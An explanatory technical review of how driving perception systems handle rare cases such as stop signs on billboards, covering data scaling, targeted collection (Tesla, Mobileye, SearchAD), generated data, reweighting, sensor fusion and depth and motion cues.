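These estimates are probably too optimistic. Naumann and colleagues fitted formulas to the smaller datasets and predicted that 4,793 hours of data would be enough to reach the error they later measured at 8,192 hours.

When the part of the network that processes images was replaced with one about twice as large, the network needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match what the smaller network achieved with 8,192. It needed 64% less data for keeping to a lane and 78% less for changing lanes, which makes up only 3% of the data. So the limit in the formula comes from the small network rather than the task. Testing only the small network might have suggested that more data had almost stopped helping.

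### Does a better prediction mean better driving?

All of these errors come from open-loop tests, in which a model predicts a path but doesn't control the car. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, so a small mistake can lead it into a position that wasn't in its training data.

At Waymo, the number of failed simulations kept falling as computation grew. A simulation counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. But at NVIDIA, in two motorway scenarios with little traffic, the average distance the car drove between departures from the drivable area levelled off at about 1 km once training data reached 256 hours.

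In Li Auto's results, scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 recorded examples of driving. The score for obeying traffic rules, the closest of these measures to reading signs, rose overall but unsteadily. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the training, which didn't directly reward following rules, so the model had to work them out from what drivers did.

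Baniodeh and colleagues think that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models of different designs. That can't be the whole explanation, since NVIDIA and Li Auto also found a mismatch when they changed the amount of data but kept the design the same. The type of input may matter more. Waymo's model was given a list of objects, which looks much the same in a simulator as on the road, while the other two were given simulated images. NVIDIA's team altered the training images to reduce the difference between simulated and real ones, but this didn't help. Its simulated tests were also far narrower than Waymo's, which makes the two hard to compare.

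### What happens when engineers add rare cases on purpose?

Zheng and colleagues also looked at rare situations separately. They divided their data into 23 types of scenario and chose two that the model handled badly, both involving manoeuvres around side roads. They then added more examples of these two types while keeping the total at 2 million.

Doubling the examples lowered the error on these scenarios by 9.7–16.9%, and quadrupling them lowered it by 22.8–32.9%. This took only hundreds or thousands of extra examples. In the formula for the whole dataset, error falls as X^(−0.188), where X is the number of examples. At that rate, a reduction of 22.8–32.9% would take four to eight times as much data, or about 8 to 17 million examples instead of 2 million. The formula describes average driving and may not fit these two scenarios exactly, but the gap between thousands and millions of extra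 examples is very large.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result with languages. They took seven languages that each made up between 0.001% and 0.267% of their data and raised each to 1% by showing the model the existing examples more often. Results in these languages improved considerably, while results in common languages became only slightly worse. Rebalancing can therefore help even without new examples. But a detector would probably learn less from one photo of a billboard repeated many times than from photos of many different billboards.

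*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 study of how prediction and planning improve with more data, also cites Zheng and colleagues for the finding that adding rare scenarios works better than adding random ones. The benefit depends on knowing which scenarios to add. Side-road manoeuvres are also fairly ordinary driving, and the researchers could pick them out automatically from maps and recorded movements, but a stop sign on a billboard does not show up in that data unless the car reacts to it.

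Zheng and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that, with enough data, their models begin to combine what they have learned and can plan in new scenes or carry out new actions. If that holds more widely, a company wouldn't need examples of every combination. But the claim is about planning a path, and it doesn't follow that a detector would learn to tell a sign on a shirt from one on a post.

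### Has anyone separated data from design on rare combinations?

Two of these studies come close. Wang and colleagues varied both dataset size and model size. Extra data helped rare languages more than common ones at every model size, and this difference was greatest in the largest models. Naumann and colleagues ran a similar experiment on lane changes and turns. In both studies, increasing data and model size together worked best, as supporters of scaling would expect.

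But both varied a model's size rather than its design, and neither tested rare combinations. Fang and colleagues compared training methods on the same images, but they tested the models on unusual photos in general. None of the experiments described here varies data and design separately and tests the models on something like a stop sign in an advertisement.

Researchers could run such an experiment without a fleet of cars. They could train an ordinary detector and one with a separate class for pictures of signs on the same street images, adding 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pictures of stop signs on billboards. Tests on new billboards would show how many examples each design needs. Tests on T-shirts printed with stop signs, which neither detector had seen in training, would show whether the training helps with other surfaces. Tests on real stop signs in front of billboards would show whether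 the detectors had learned to ignore any sign near an advertisement, as Jalopnik's writer feared.

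## Can the rare examples be found or made on purpose?

That experiment would need up to 10,000 pictures of stop signs on billboards. If one street image in a million shows such a billboard, a company would need to check about ten billion images to collect that many by chance. It can instead search its recordings with software or generate artificial images. It can also stage scenes with real objects, as Waymo did with school buses, though staging thousands of different scenes would be slow.

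### How Tesla collected hidden stop signs

The best-known search method is Tesla's data engine, a loop that finds a model's failures, gathers similar examples from Tesla's fleet of cars, labels them and retrains the model. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained it using stop signs as an example in two conference talks in 2020.

Roboflow (2020), which sells software for managing image datasets, lists the kinds of stop sign he showed in the second talk. Some were partly hidden by other objects, and some weren't on posts. Some didn't require drivers to stop. Others applied only at certain times, such as those on school buses, on swinging gates or in a worker's hands.

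*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article about the first talk, describes how Karpathy's team dealt with signs behind leaves:

1. Engineers noticed that the detector's boxes around these signs flickered.
2. They used images they already had to train a rough detector for partly hidden stop signs.
3. They sent this detector to customers' cars with instructions to send back similar images, which gave them tens of thousands of new examples.
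4. They used the new examples to make the model more accurate, then added it to the software that runs in the cars.

A box usually flickers because the sign's score is close to the threshold, so small changes between frames push it above or below. Researchers can therefore use flicker to find images that the detector has trouble with, without having to label them first.

The rough detector doesn't have to be very good. Suppose the fleet's cameras record a billion images, and 1,000 of them show a stop sign behind leaves. If the rough detector flags 30% of those and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest, the cars send back 300 images with a hidden sign and about 10,000 without one. Annotators then find a hidden sign in about one of every 34 images they check, instead of one in a million. Training on those 300 images should improve the detector, so the next round finds more. The wrongly flagged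 images are useful for training too, because they are examples of what the detector mistakes for hidden signs.

Roboflow reports that Tesla's cars sent back millions of images a day, and that the team spent as much time choosing test images as training images. It quotes Karpathy: "Your dataset is alive, and your labeling instructions are changing all the time." For stop signs, those instructions cover whether to draw a box around a sign that doesn't apply.

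Neither account gives the detector's accuracy before and after the new images, so it is unclear how much they helped. The best published evidence for this kind of targeted collection is still Li Auto's experiment with side roads, in which adding at most a few thousand examples cut the error by up to a third.

Flicker also wouldn't reveal every failure. A detector that gives a stop sign on a billboard a score of 0.999 will probably draw a box around it in every frame. To find that error, engineers need a signal from outside the detector, such as a driver pressing the accelerator after the car brakes, or a map that shows no stop sign there.

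### Searching for rare objects with words and pictures

Engineers who know what they are looking for can also search their recordings with a description or an example picture. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for 90 rare categories, including wheelchairs, loose animals, and road signs that are temporarily not in force.

The team, led from Mercedes-Benz, combined 11 existing driving datasets into a collection of 423,798 images. Annotators spent eight months and over 7,000 hours checking every image for the 90 categories, averaging more than a minute per image. Each of the 30 rarest categories appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images set aside for training and validation, and some appear in fewer than 50.

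Other collections of rare road objects, such as CODA, contain preselected scenes. Preselection saves work, but it makes rare objects look more common than they are, and automatic selection can leave out the hardest cases. Testing a search tool on such a collection would probably overstate how well it works.

Most of the search methods turn each image into lists of numbers in advance. They do the same with the query, which is either text (a few keywords and four descriptions) or five example pictures, and then rank the images by how closely their numbers match. Embacher and colleagues scored each ranking by its average precision and took the mean over all 90 categories:

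| Method | Search by text | Search by example pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NARADIO, the best without extra training | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| BLIP2 | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned on SearchAD's training images | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Grounding DINO | 5.3% | 7.6% |

These scores are low but far better than chance. For a category that appears in 250 of 345,000 images, a random ranking would score about 0.07%. By another of the study's measures, if 100 images show a certain object, NARADIO's first 100 results for a text search would contain about 18 of them on average.

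In one check, 44 of NARADIO's first 50 results for open car boots were correct. Its average precision for that category was only 7.6%, so most of the other images with open boots were far down the list. Results like these may still be enough to start a data engine, which needs only a first batch of examples.

BLIP2 scored 13.5% on the largest third of objects but only 1.5% on the smallest third. Software that first picked out likely objects and then compared each one separately raised BLIP2's score for picture searches from 8.0% to 12.5%, a larger gain than the model got from fine-tuning on thousands of labelled images.

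### Real animals, statues and road signs

A company looking for pictures of stop signs needs a search that can tell an object from its likeness. SearchAD offers a rough test of this because it has separate categories for real animals and statues of animals. It includes both for three species, and NARADIO's text searches scored as follows:

| Animal | Real | Statue |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 28.3% | 0.01% |
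| Deer | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| Horse | 4.8% | 6.6% |

The deer statues are less of an exception than they seem. Nearly every method scored almost exactly one third on them, which would happen if the test set had three such images and a search ranked one first and the others thousands of places lower. The average score across all species was 17% for real animals and 11% for statues, but the statue average falls to 5% without the deer statues. Statues may also be harder to find because there are fewer of them, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model confuses them with real animals.

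The searches for cows show the confusion more clearly. All eight text methods returned at least one road sign with a picture of a cow among their first five results. NARADIO returned animal signs more often when searching for cows than when searching for animal signs. These results count as errors under SearchAD's labelling rules, which also exclude a dog on a poster or a picture of a ball.

SearchAD has a category for signs that are temporarily not in force, though it has none for stop signs on billboards. No text search scored above 0.15% on that category, and the best picture search scored 0.84%. These signs presumably look like any others except for whatever shows that drivers can ignore them, so a search for them may return mostly signs that are in force.

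### Why the rarest things are hardest to find

Embacher and colleagues found that common categories are generally easier to search for than rare ones. NARADIO scored 59% on traffic cones and 42% on tunnels, but 0.3% on harvesters and 0.05% on bicycles on car roofs.

This creates a circular problem for a data engine. Engineers search for more examples because the detector was trained on too few, but the search model may have been too. In the earlier example with a billion images, suppose the rough detector flags 1% of the hidden signs instead of 30%. The cars then send back ten useful images among about 10,000 useless ones. Annotators have to check about 1,000 images for each hidden sign, and ten new examples may not improve the detector enough to make the next round much better.

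The search also favours examples that resemble those the model was trained on. A rough detector trained on signs behind green leaves may add thousands more such signs to the dataset but none behind snow or scaffolding.

A stronger search model can find some of the rare examples that the car's detector misses. It can be much larger than the detector because it can run on a company's servers, and it may have learned about harvesters or printed T-shirts from the web. But speed still matters. Grounding DINO took more than 20 hours to search SearchAD's test set of about 79,000 images because it has to process the images again for each new text query. BLIP2 took under six seconds, or 0.3 seconds with an index that slightly lowered its accuracy.

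### Scenario boosting

Mobileye wants to automate the first step of the loop, in which someone notices a failure and works out what caused it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call their method scenario boosting. It is meant to strengthen the weak training signal from rare cases, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write its goal as

min over θ of max over s of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s).

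Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and s is a scenario that can be named in words, such as "stop sign on a billboard". G(s) supplies many labelled examples of that scenario, and ℓ is the loss on each one. The method looks for the scenario with the highest average loss, then trains the network to reduce it. Some invented numbers show how this differs from ordinary training:

| Scenario | Share of images | Average loss |
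|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | 99.99% | 0.02 |
| Stop signs behind leaves | 0.0099% | 0.8 |
| Stop signs on billboards | 0.0001% | 6.9 |

The billboards barely affect the average loss, so ordinary training does little to reduce their loss. Scenario boosting starts with the billboards because their loss of 6.9 is the highest in the table. Once training has reduced their loss to below 0.8, signs behind leaves have the highest loss, and the method moves on to them.

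Boosting, an older technique, gives more weight to the individual examples that a model gets wrong. It would give a single mislabelled photo with a loss of 9 more weight than all the billboards. Averaging over many examples of a scenario reduces the effect of such errors.

To find the scenarios, Mobileye uses Meteor, an AI agent built on a vision-language model. It can search millions of hours of driving, for which another model has written descriptions of about 120 words per clip and scored features such as visibility and rarity. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua walk through an example with pedestrians:

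1. Meteor examines cases that the current detector got wrong and suggests an explanation. In this example, the detector seems to need a visible head, torso and legs, so it gives people low scores when bulky clothes or other objects hide part of the body.
2. Meteor writes five searches, including "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood".
3. It runs the detector on the images that come back. If their average loss is significantly higher than usual, it accepts the explanation.
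4. The images go into the training set. If there are too few real ones, a generative model can make more.

The third step is the most useful addition to Tesla's loop as Karpathy described it, because it checks whether a failure is part of a pattern before anyone works on a fix. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't report how many hidden pedestrians the detector found before and after training, or whether it got better or worse at finding ordinary ones.

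Meteor also depends on the labels, because it starts from failures on the training set. If annotators labeled the stop signs on billboards as real ones, detecting them as real doesn't count as a failure, so Meteor has no failure to start from.

Taking the maximum also causes trouble when a scene stays ambiguous however long the network trains, such as a stop sign so far away that it covers only three pixels. If that scenario keeps the highest loss, the formula keeps selecting it instead of a problem that training could fix. The formula also doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs or how dangerous it is. Engineers could add limits or weights for this, but they would then have to decide again which rare cases matter.

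### Rare data that already exists

Companies may not have to collect every rare example themselves. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have already recorded many useful scenes and then neglected them. They found 647 papers since 2012 that introduced new datasets of real driving, from nearly 50 countries, but a few of these datasets receive most of the citations. The three most widely used, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, cover only a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

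Alpamayo 1.5, a recent driving model, was tested on recordings from India and from bad weather in northern Europe to see whether the neglected data contains anything new. The model misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to give priority to. SAM3, a general model for outlining objects, failed on some emergency vehicles that look different from those in standard datasets.

These are selected examples rather than error rates, and Yoo and colleagues call them qualitative. They show that neglected datasets can expose failures, but these datasets may still be too small to fix them. Many are small or have sparse labels. Others have broken download links, or use file formats and camera positions that make them hard to combine.

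SearchAD supports the argument more firmly because all of its rare objects came from existing datasets, including some of the best known. The Mapillary sign dataset contains at least one example of each of the 90 categories, although its original labels cover only traffic signs. Anyone who had downloaded it already had pictures of wheelchairs and harvesters but no quick way to find them.

### Filling in the missing camera views

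Dashcam videos are another large source of rare scenes, but they usually show only the view ahead, while many driving models need several cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that adds the missing views. The generator first estimates how the camera moved, then creates side and rear videos one after another, using the front video and the views it has already made to keep them consistent.

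They tested the results by training Alpamayo R1, a driving model that uses four camera views. Two of these came from the real front video, one of them a magnified crop, and the generator made the left and right views. The trained models then drove through rare situations in a simulator, such as roadworks and encounters with unusual vehicles:

| Extra training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
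|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Rare clips with all views real | 0.764 | 0% |
| Rare clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 with generated views. But random clips alone raised the score to 0.716, about 85% of that improvement. The rare clips also appear to have been added to the random ones, so the two models that used them probably trained on more data overall. The score with random clips is the fairer baseline. Compared with it, real rare clips added 0.048 and those with generated views added 0.032.

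The collision rates are weak evidence because they seem to come from only about 18 cases. Liu and colleagues describe a test of 53 events, but the percentages in their results fit a smaller set of eight complex junctions, six unusual vehicles, two scenes with cyclists and two with roadworks. If so, the model trained on random clips collided in two of the 18 cases and the models trained on rare clips in none, a difference that could easily be chance. A model with no collisions in 18 cases could still have a true collision rate as high as about 15%.

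Adding more rare clips from another source, Waymo videos with generated side views, didn't help overall. The average score stayed at 0.748 and the collision rate rose to 5.6%, or one case in 18. Scores improved for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 at complex junctions. Liu and colleagues think the Waymo videos contained the wrong kind of junction. The original rare clips included 62 scenes of a worker or police officer directing traffic, and the Waymo clips included none. This explanation is uncertain because there were so few test cases, but it fits the earlier finding that more data helps most when it contains the situations a model gets wrong.

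This experiment also provides little evidence about whether a generator can invent rare scenes. The front view was always real, so the generator never had to create the unusual vehicle or the roadworks ahead. The side views it generated were only roughly accurate. On new scenes, a typical pixel differed from the real video by between a fifth and a quarter of the full brightness range. The driving model may have worked despite these errors because the front camera showed most of what mattered.

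### Generating trucks that carry trees

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) generated whole scenes, including the rare object. Their model, developed at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, produces multi-camera video and matching lidar data. Engineers choose the weather, the road layout and the car's route. They can also set each object's position and class, and provide a reference picture and written description of it.

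General driving data didn't give the researchers reliable control over rare objects, and they often had fewer than five clips of the object they wanted, so they adapted the generator separately to each object. Half of the extra training clips showed the rare object and half showed ordinary driving, so that the generator could still produce normal scenes. They kept the original network fixed and trained only a small set of added parameters for a few hundred steps.

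They tested the method on trucks that carry trees, adding 500 generated clips to a training set of 50,000 real ones:

| Result | Real clips only | With 500 generated clips |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-carrying trucks found | 1.0% | 69.7% |
| Mean average precision on the regular test set | 66.7% | 66.8% |

The improvement is very large for a 1% increase in data, and the added data had almost no effect on ordinary objects. This is the strongest result here in favour of generated examples. The two figures don't show how much the generator contributed, because it learned about these trucks from a few real clips, and showing the detector those same clips many times might also have raised its recall. A truck loaded with trees is also large and distinctive, so it is probably easier to learn than the difference between a real stop sign and a picture of one.

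Generated clips also come with labels, because an engineer who asks for a stop sign on a billboard already knows that the sign is printed and where it should appear. But the generator doesn't always follow the request. When Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check the generated objects, 63% matched their reference picture and 59% matched their written description. If the generator puts a real sign on a post when the engineer asked for one printed on a billboard, the label is wrong. In the EuroCity Persons experiment, false labels on lookalikes made the pedestrian detector considerably worse, so engineers would need to check these clips before training on them.

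### What a generator can't supply

A generator needs a source of information about a rare object. If its training data included no trucks carrying trees, it can only infer from a description how the branches hang over the back and hide the lights. Cheng and colleagues supplied that information with a few real clips. In another version of their method, an engineer replaces an ordinary object with a rare one in the first frame of a video, and the generator carries the new object through the rest. This version needs no clips of the rare object, but the person or tool editing the frame still needs information about what the object looks like.

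Rare combinations should be easier to generate than unfamiliar objects. A generator trained on many images of billboards and many of stop signs may be able to combine the two even if none of those images does. Thinking of the combination is harder. Nobody outside Tesla seems to have discussed stop signs on school-bus billboards until Weedman's car braked for one. After that, an engineer could have requested thousands of variations.

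Motion and behaviour are harder to simulate than appearance. A construction worker in a generated video might hold a convincing stop sign but turn it at the wrong moment, or wave cars forward while still showing "stop". A driving model trained on such clips could learn the wrong response.

Testing on generated scenes can hide these mistakes. If the same generator makes both the training and test clips, a detector can score well by learning how billboards look in that generator's clips and still fail on real billboards.

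## Do different detectors, sensors or maps help?

Engineers who can't find or generate enough rare examples can change how a detector learns from the ones they have, or give the car other evidence, such as depth, several frames or a map. Which of these helps depends on the kind of rarity. The detector may have been trained on too few strollers, or it may have been trained on thousands of stop signs but still mistake a printed picture of one for a real sign.

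### Oversampling and reweighting

For rare classes, a common remedy is repeat-factor sampling, which shows the network images of those classes more often. If a fraction f of the training images contain a class, its repeat factor is

r = max(1, √(t / f)),

where t is a threshold that engineers choose. An image takes the factor of the rarest class in it. With t = 0.001 and a million images, the formula gives:

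| Class | Images that contain it | Repeat factor | Times shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 900,000 | 1 | 900,000 |
| Wheelchairs | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| Horse-drawn carriages | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Cars now outnumber carriages by 9,000 to 1 instead of 90,000 to 1. But the network still sees only ten different carriage images.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on a rare class by a weight, without changing the mix of images. A weight of 10 has roughly the same average effect as showing the object ten times. The weight can also apply to a single box, whereas repeating a whole image also repeats all the cars in it. *LVIS Challenge Track Technical Report 1st Place Solution* (2021), the winning entry in that year's contest, reduced this repetition by pasting copies of rare objects into other images.

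Both methods usually measure rarity by class label, so a stop sign on a billboard gets a repeat factor of 1 if annotators label it as an ordinary stop sign.

Suppose instead that annotators left printed signs unlabelled and engineers gave them extra weight in training. In the earlier example, one octagon in 1,000 was printed, and a network that couldn't distinguish printed signs from real ones gave both a score of 0.999. If each printed sign has a weight of 100, the score that minimises the loss falls to 999 / (999 + 100), or about 0.91, for both. The network can score them differently only if it starts to use the billboard's frame. The extra weight makes that more likely, because printed signs now account for much more of the loss.

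### Results on LVIS

Researchers often test these methods on LVIS, a set of everyday photos with 1,203 classes. *MosaicFusion* (2023) counts 337 of them as rare, meaning they appear in one to ten training images.

Collecting more photos of the same kind doesn't remove the rare classes, because new ones keep turning up. *LVIS* (2019) reports 977 classes in the first 5,000 images of its dataset. With 57,000 training images, roughly three quarters of the classes still appeared in 100 images or fewer.

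Changes to both data and method have improved results on rare classes. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) pasted computer-generated objects into LVIS photos. The additions ranged from 1,800 objects to 727,000, and the largest gave every class at least 1,000 images. Average precision on rare classes rose by 0.9 to 7.6 points.

*Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) added no images. It extended three existing reweighting methods to also account for how difficult each class is. On COCO-LT, a long-tailed version of COCO, this raised precision on the rarest classes by 4.7 to 5.8 points. The datasets and detectors differ, so the two results don't show which approach is better. But changing the loss can help about as much as adding a large amount of generated data.

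### Long-tailed 3D detection

Driving researchers have tested rare classes mainly on 3D detection, where a detector must locate each object in space. The standard test on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, covers ten classes and leaves out strollers. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) retrained existing detectors on 18 classes. CenterPoint, a strong lidar detector, had an average precision of only 0.1% for both strollers and children.

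Peri and colleagues warn that oversampling rare classes causes more false positives on them, because the detector sees them more often in training than on the road. When they switched it off for the last five of 20 passes through the data, the lidar detector CenterPoint's score on rare classes rose from 4.3% to 7.4%, but its score on common ones fell from 77.1% to 73.8%. PointPillars, another lidar detector, got worse on both.

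*GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) raises the repeat factor further for objects that lidar measures poorly. Bicycles and trailers are both uncommon in nuScenes, but a bicycle returns about 17 lidar points on average and a trailer about 240. The method raises the factor from 2.58 to 5.61 for bicycles, but only from 2.06 to 2.63 for trailers.

Mean average precision rose by 0.9 points over four runs, and the score for bicycles rose from 30.6% to 35.9% in one run. Results on KITTI, an older dataset, did not improve consistently. Cyclists appear in only 514 of its training frames, so a high factor mostly repeats the same few scenes.

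Ahmed and colleagues credit the lidar measure for the gain because oversampling by frequency alone gave the same score as no oversampling, to four decimal places, in two separate runs. But different ways of sampling images should almost never give identical scores, so the frequency-only oversampling may not have been working. If it wasn't, ordinary oversampling could explain part of the gain.

### How much came from data and how much from method

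Combining lidar with a camera produced a larger improvement. Lidar locates a small object accurately but returns too few points to show whether it is a stroller, while a camera can identify the object but not locate it exactly. Peri and colleagues discarded lidar detections that had no camera detection nearby. Together with their other changes, this raised the score for strollers from 0.1% to 31.6%.

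Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, developed this further and have since added comparisons with detectors from 2026. They project each lidar box onto the image and match it to the camera box that overlaps it. If the labels differ, they keep the camera's label and the lidar's position. If the labels agree, they combine the two probabilities and divide by how common the class is:

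p(class | both) ∝ p(class | camera) × p(class | lidar) / p(class).

Suppose one object in 1,000 is a stroller, and a camera detector and a lidar detector each estimate a 10% chance that a particular object is one. Each estimate is 100 times the base rate. If the two detectors make their errors independently, combining their estimates gives about a 92% chance that the object is a stroller.

Their results, in percent, show what each step added:

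| Step | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, lidar only | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| Also train on broader categories, such as "pedestrian" for a child | 77.1 | 4.3 |
| Add a camera detector | 78.8 | 16.9 |
| Train the camera detector on additional data | 79.8 | 23.5 |
| Adjust the two detectors' scores to make them comparable | 80.2 | 27.1 |
| Combine the probabilities | 80.7 | 29.2 |

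The additional data accounts for 6.6 of the 25.7 points gained on rare classes, or about a quarter, and the camera detector accounts for nearly half. But such detectors usually start from weights trained on large collections of ordinary photos, so some of that gain may also come from data. The gains from the last two steps may be overstated, because Ma and colleagues seem to have tuned those steps on the same validation set they used for the final results.

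A better general design helped much less with rare classes than a design made for them. CCF, a 2026 general detector that also uses both sensors, scored 79.8% on common classes but only 9.2% on rare ones. FOMO-3D, which was built for rare classes, scored 27.6% on them.

When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detections with perfect ones, the score on rare classes rose to 73.6%. So the main weakness is recognizing the object in the image, which more varied photos could improve.

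The combined system needs more computing power than CenterPoint alone. On the researchers' hardware, CenterPoint took 323 milliseconds per scan and used 4 GB of memory. The combined system took 360 milliseconds and used 12.5 GB when both detectors ran at once, or took 683 milliseconds when they ran one after the other. At 50 km/h, a car travels 5 metres in 360 milliseconds and over 9 metres in 683.

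The system also discards any camera detection that lidar doesn't confirm, and in some scenes it missed partly hidden cars that the camera had found. It still does poorly on distant objects, scoring 40.5% on strollers beyond 30 metres but 1.5% on children and zero on police officers.

These methods work on rare classes. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) addresses rare appearances of a common class. Its method estimates how unusual each object's features are and selects the most unusual objects for training. The paper reports a 31% improvement on rare objects, such as vehicles with irregular shapes. The gain came from choosing training data better, as in Tesla's search for hidden stop signs.

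### Objects outside the class list

Reweighting doesn't help with a class that annotators never labelled. In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on 1,500 real scenes containing nearly 6,000 unusual objects, such as dogs, strollers and traffic cones. More than 90% of the objects belonged to classes that are not on a standard list of road users.

They measured average recall, which is the share of objects the detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict rules for how well a box must fit. In the column for all CODA objects, a box counts even if its label is wrong:

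| Detector | Training set | Ordinary test images | All CODA objects | Familiar classes in CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | SODA10M | 46.9% | 6.8% | 23.9% |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 40.7% | 10.7% | 24.4% |
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% |

The best result, 12.8%, is low partly because of the strict scoring rules. When a box only had to meet the usual standard of half overlap, the same detector still found only 23% of the objects.

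RetinaNet beats Faster R-CNN on both training sets in the table, but its lead may come partly from its tendency to draw many more boxes, since extra boxes raise recall without a penalty. When the researchers allowed only ten boxes per image, the two detectors trained on SODA10M scored 5.4% and 4.9%. The table is therefore weak evidence that design matters more than data.

The training set made a clearer difference to Faster R-CNN, which improved from 6.8% to 10.7% when trained on BDD100K. Li and colleagues attribute BDD100K's advantage to its longer list of labelled classes, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

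ORE is an open-world detector, which can mark an object as "unknown". It found slightly more objects overall than Faster R-CNN, the design it builds on, but did worse on familiar classes and found only 3.4% of objects from unfamiliar classes. Detectors that can learn a class from a single example also did poorly, with an average recall of at most 6.7%.

A method that used lidar did better at finding unusual objects, which a car can avoid without knowing what they are. To find candidate scenes for CODA, the team removed the ground from the lidar data and grouped the remaining points into objects. They then used camera images to discard buildings, vegetation and anything an ordinary detector recognized. On the team's hand-selected scenes, this procedure found 45% of large unusual objects and 24% of medium ones at half overlap, compared with 8% and 7% for Faster R-CNN.

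However, the procedure raises many false alarms. It flagged about 10% of a million scenes, and people judged that only 1,057 of the flagged scenes, or about one in 100, contained a valid case. Some of the others probably contained real objects that didn't meet the team's criteria, but a car that braked for every flagged group of points would be very unpleasant to ride in.

### Do newer open-vocabulary detectors solve this?

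CODA's results are from 2022, before open-vocabulary detectors were widely used. Engineers can make these detectors look for a new kind of object by giving them a phrase, such as "wheelchair" or "loose tyre", without new labels. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) reports that multimodal language models, which can also take phrases, generally did better than traditional detectors on LVIS.

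Evidence from roads is less encouraging. SearchAD tested how well models find the few images of rare road objects in a large collection, and Grounding DINO did poorly, though this task is harder than checking one scene.

Ma and colleagues also tried Grounding DINO as their camera detector and got 26.0% on rare classes, compared with 29.2% for Co-DINO, which has a fixed class list. This suggests that training on language gives no automatic advantage once labelled examples are available. It doesn't test how well Grounding DINO finds a class from its name alone, because they had retrained both detectors on the driving classes.

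Someone also has to write the phrases that tell the detector what to find. A detector prompted with "dog" and "tyre" may miss a fallen ladder, while a phrase as broad as "obstacle" may match much of the street. Using separate phrases for real and printed signs can also cause errors, as it did when OWL-ViT mislabelled a real sign.

### What depth shows

Depth measurements can resolve the ambiguity between size and distance in a single image. In the earlier example, the real sign, the shirt and the billboard all spanned 1.4 degrees. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart would get about seven points across each, so an error of one point would change the calculated width by about a seventh. The true widths differ by a factor of at least 2.5, so the three are easy to tell apart.

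Two cameras can do the same job less precisely. If they are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object at distance Z shifts by f × B / Z pixels between the two images. With f = 2,000 and B = 0.3, the real sign, 30 metres away, shifts by 20 pixels and the billboard, 120 metres away, shifts by 5. An error of a quarter of a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 0.4 metres for the sign and 6 metres for the billboard, which is small enough to tell the two distances apart.

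Depth also shows what surrounds the octagon. A sign on a post has empty space around it, a billboard extends beyond the octagon at the same depth on every side, and a shirt bends around a body with arms and legs.

Depth helps least with a life-size stop sign printed on a small roadside board. The only difference in depth between it and a real sign is the board around it, and real signs can also have a flat surface behind them when they hang on walls, fences or the sides of buses.

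Engineers disagree about how much extra sensors help. Ben Nassi and his colleagues showed that displaying false signs and figures could make driver-assistance systems brake. In *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article republished by Ben-Gurion University, Charlie Miller of the robotaxi company Cruise argues that this wouldn't work on cars with lidar, because lidar measures distance and velocity regardless of what a billboard displays.

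Miller's argument is strong for a picture of a pedestrian, because lidar can show that nobody is standing there. It is weaker for a sign, because lidar can't read the word STOP and detecting a flat screen wouldn't rule out a sign, so the car has to rely on the camera. The researchers didn't test any cars with lidar, so they couldn't settle the question.

Nassi said that ignoring anything a second sensor doesn't confirm would probably cause some accidents. Suppose a camera detects 99% of pedestrians and lidar 98%, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes only when both detect a pedestrian would miss about 30 in 1,000, compared with 10 for the camera alone. According to Nassi, Tesla at the time trusted the camera alone when it showed an obstacle or a sign.

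### What several frames add

A single moving camera can also distinguish pictures from real objects, because nearby things move across the image faster than distant ones. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, with a real sign 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, and a tree directly behind the sign, 60 metres ahead of the car. In 200 milliseconds the sign moves about 20 pixels and the tree about 10. A printed sign and the printed scenery around it are at the same distance, so they move together.

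*EyeDAS* (Levy, Nassi and colleagues, 2022) tested a related idea on 2,000 objects in dashcam videos from seven cities. The objects were people, animals and vehicles, and about 5% of them were pictures on billboards. The software crops each object and its immediate surroundings from frames 200 milliseconds apart, then measures how much the blur, sharpness, colours and edges change. A small classifier combines the four measurements.

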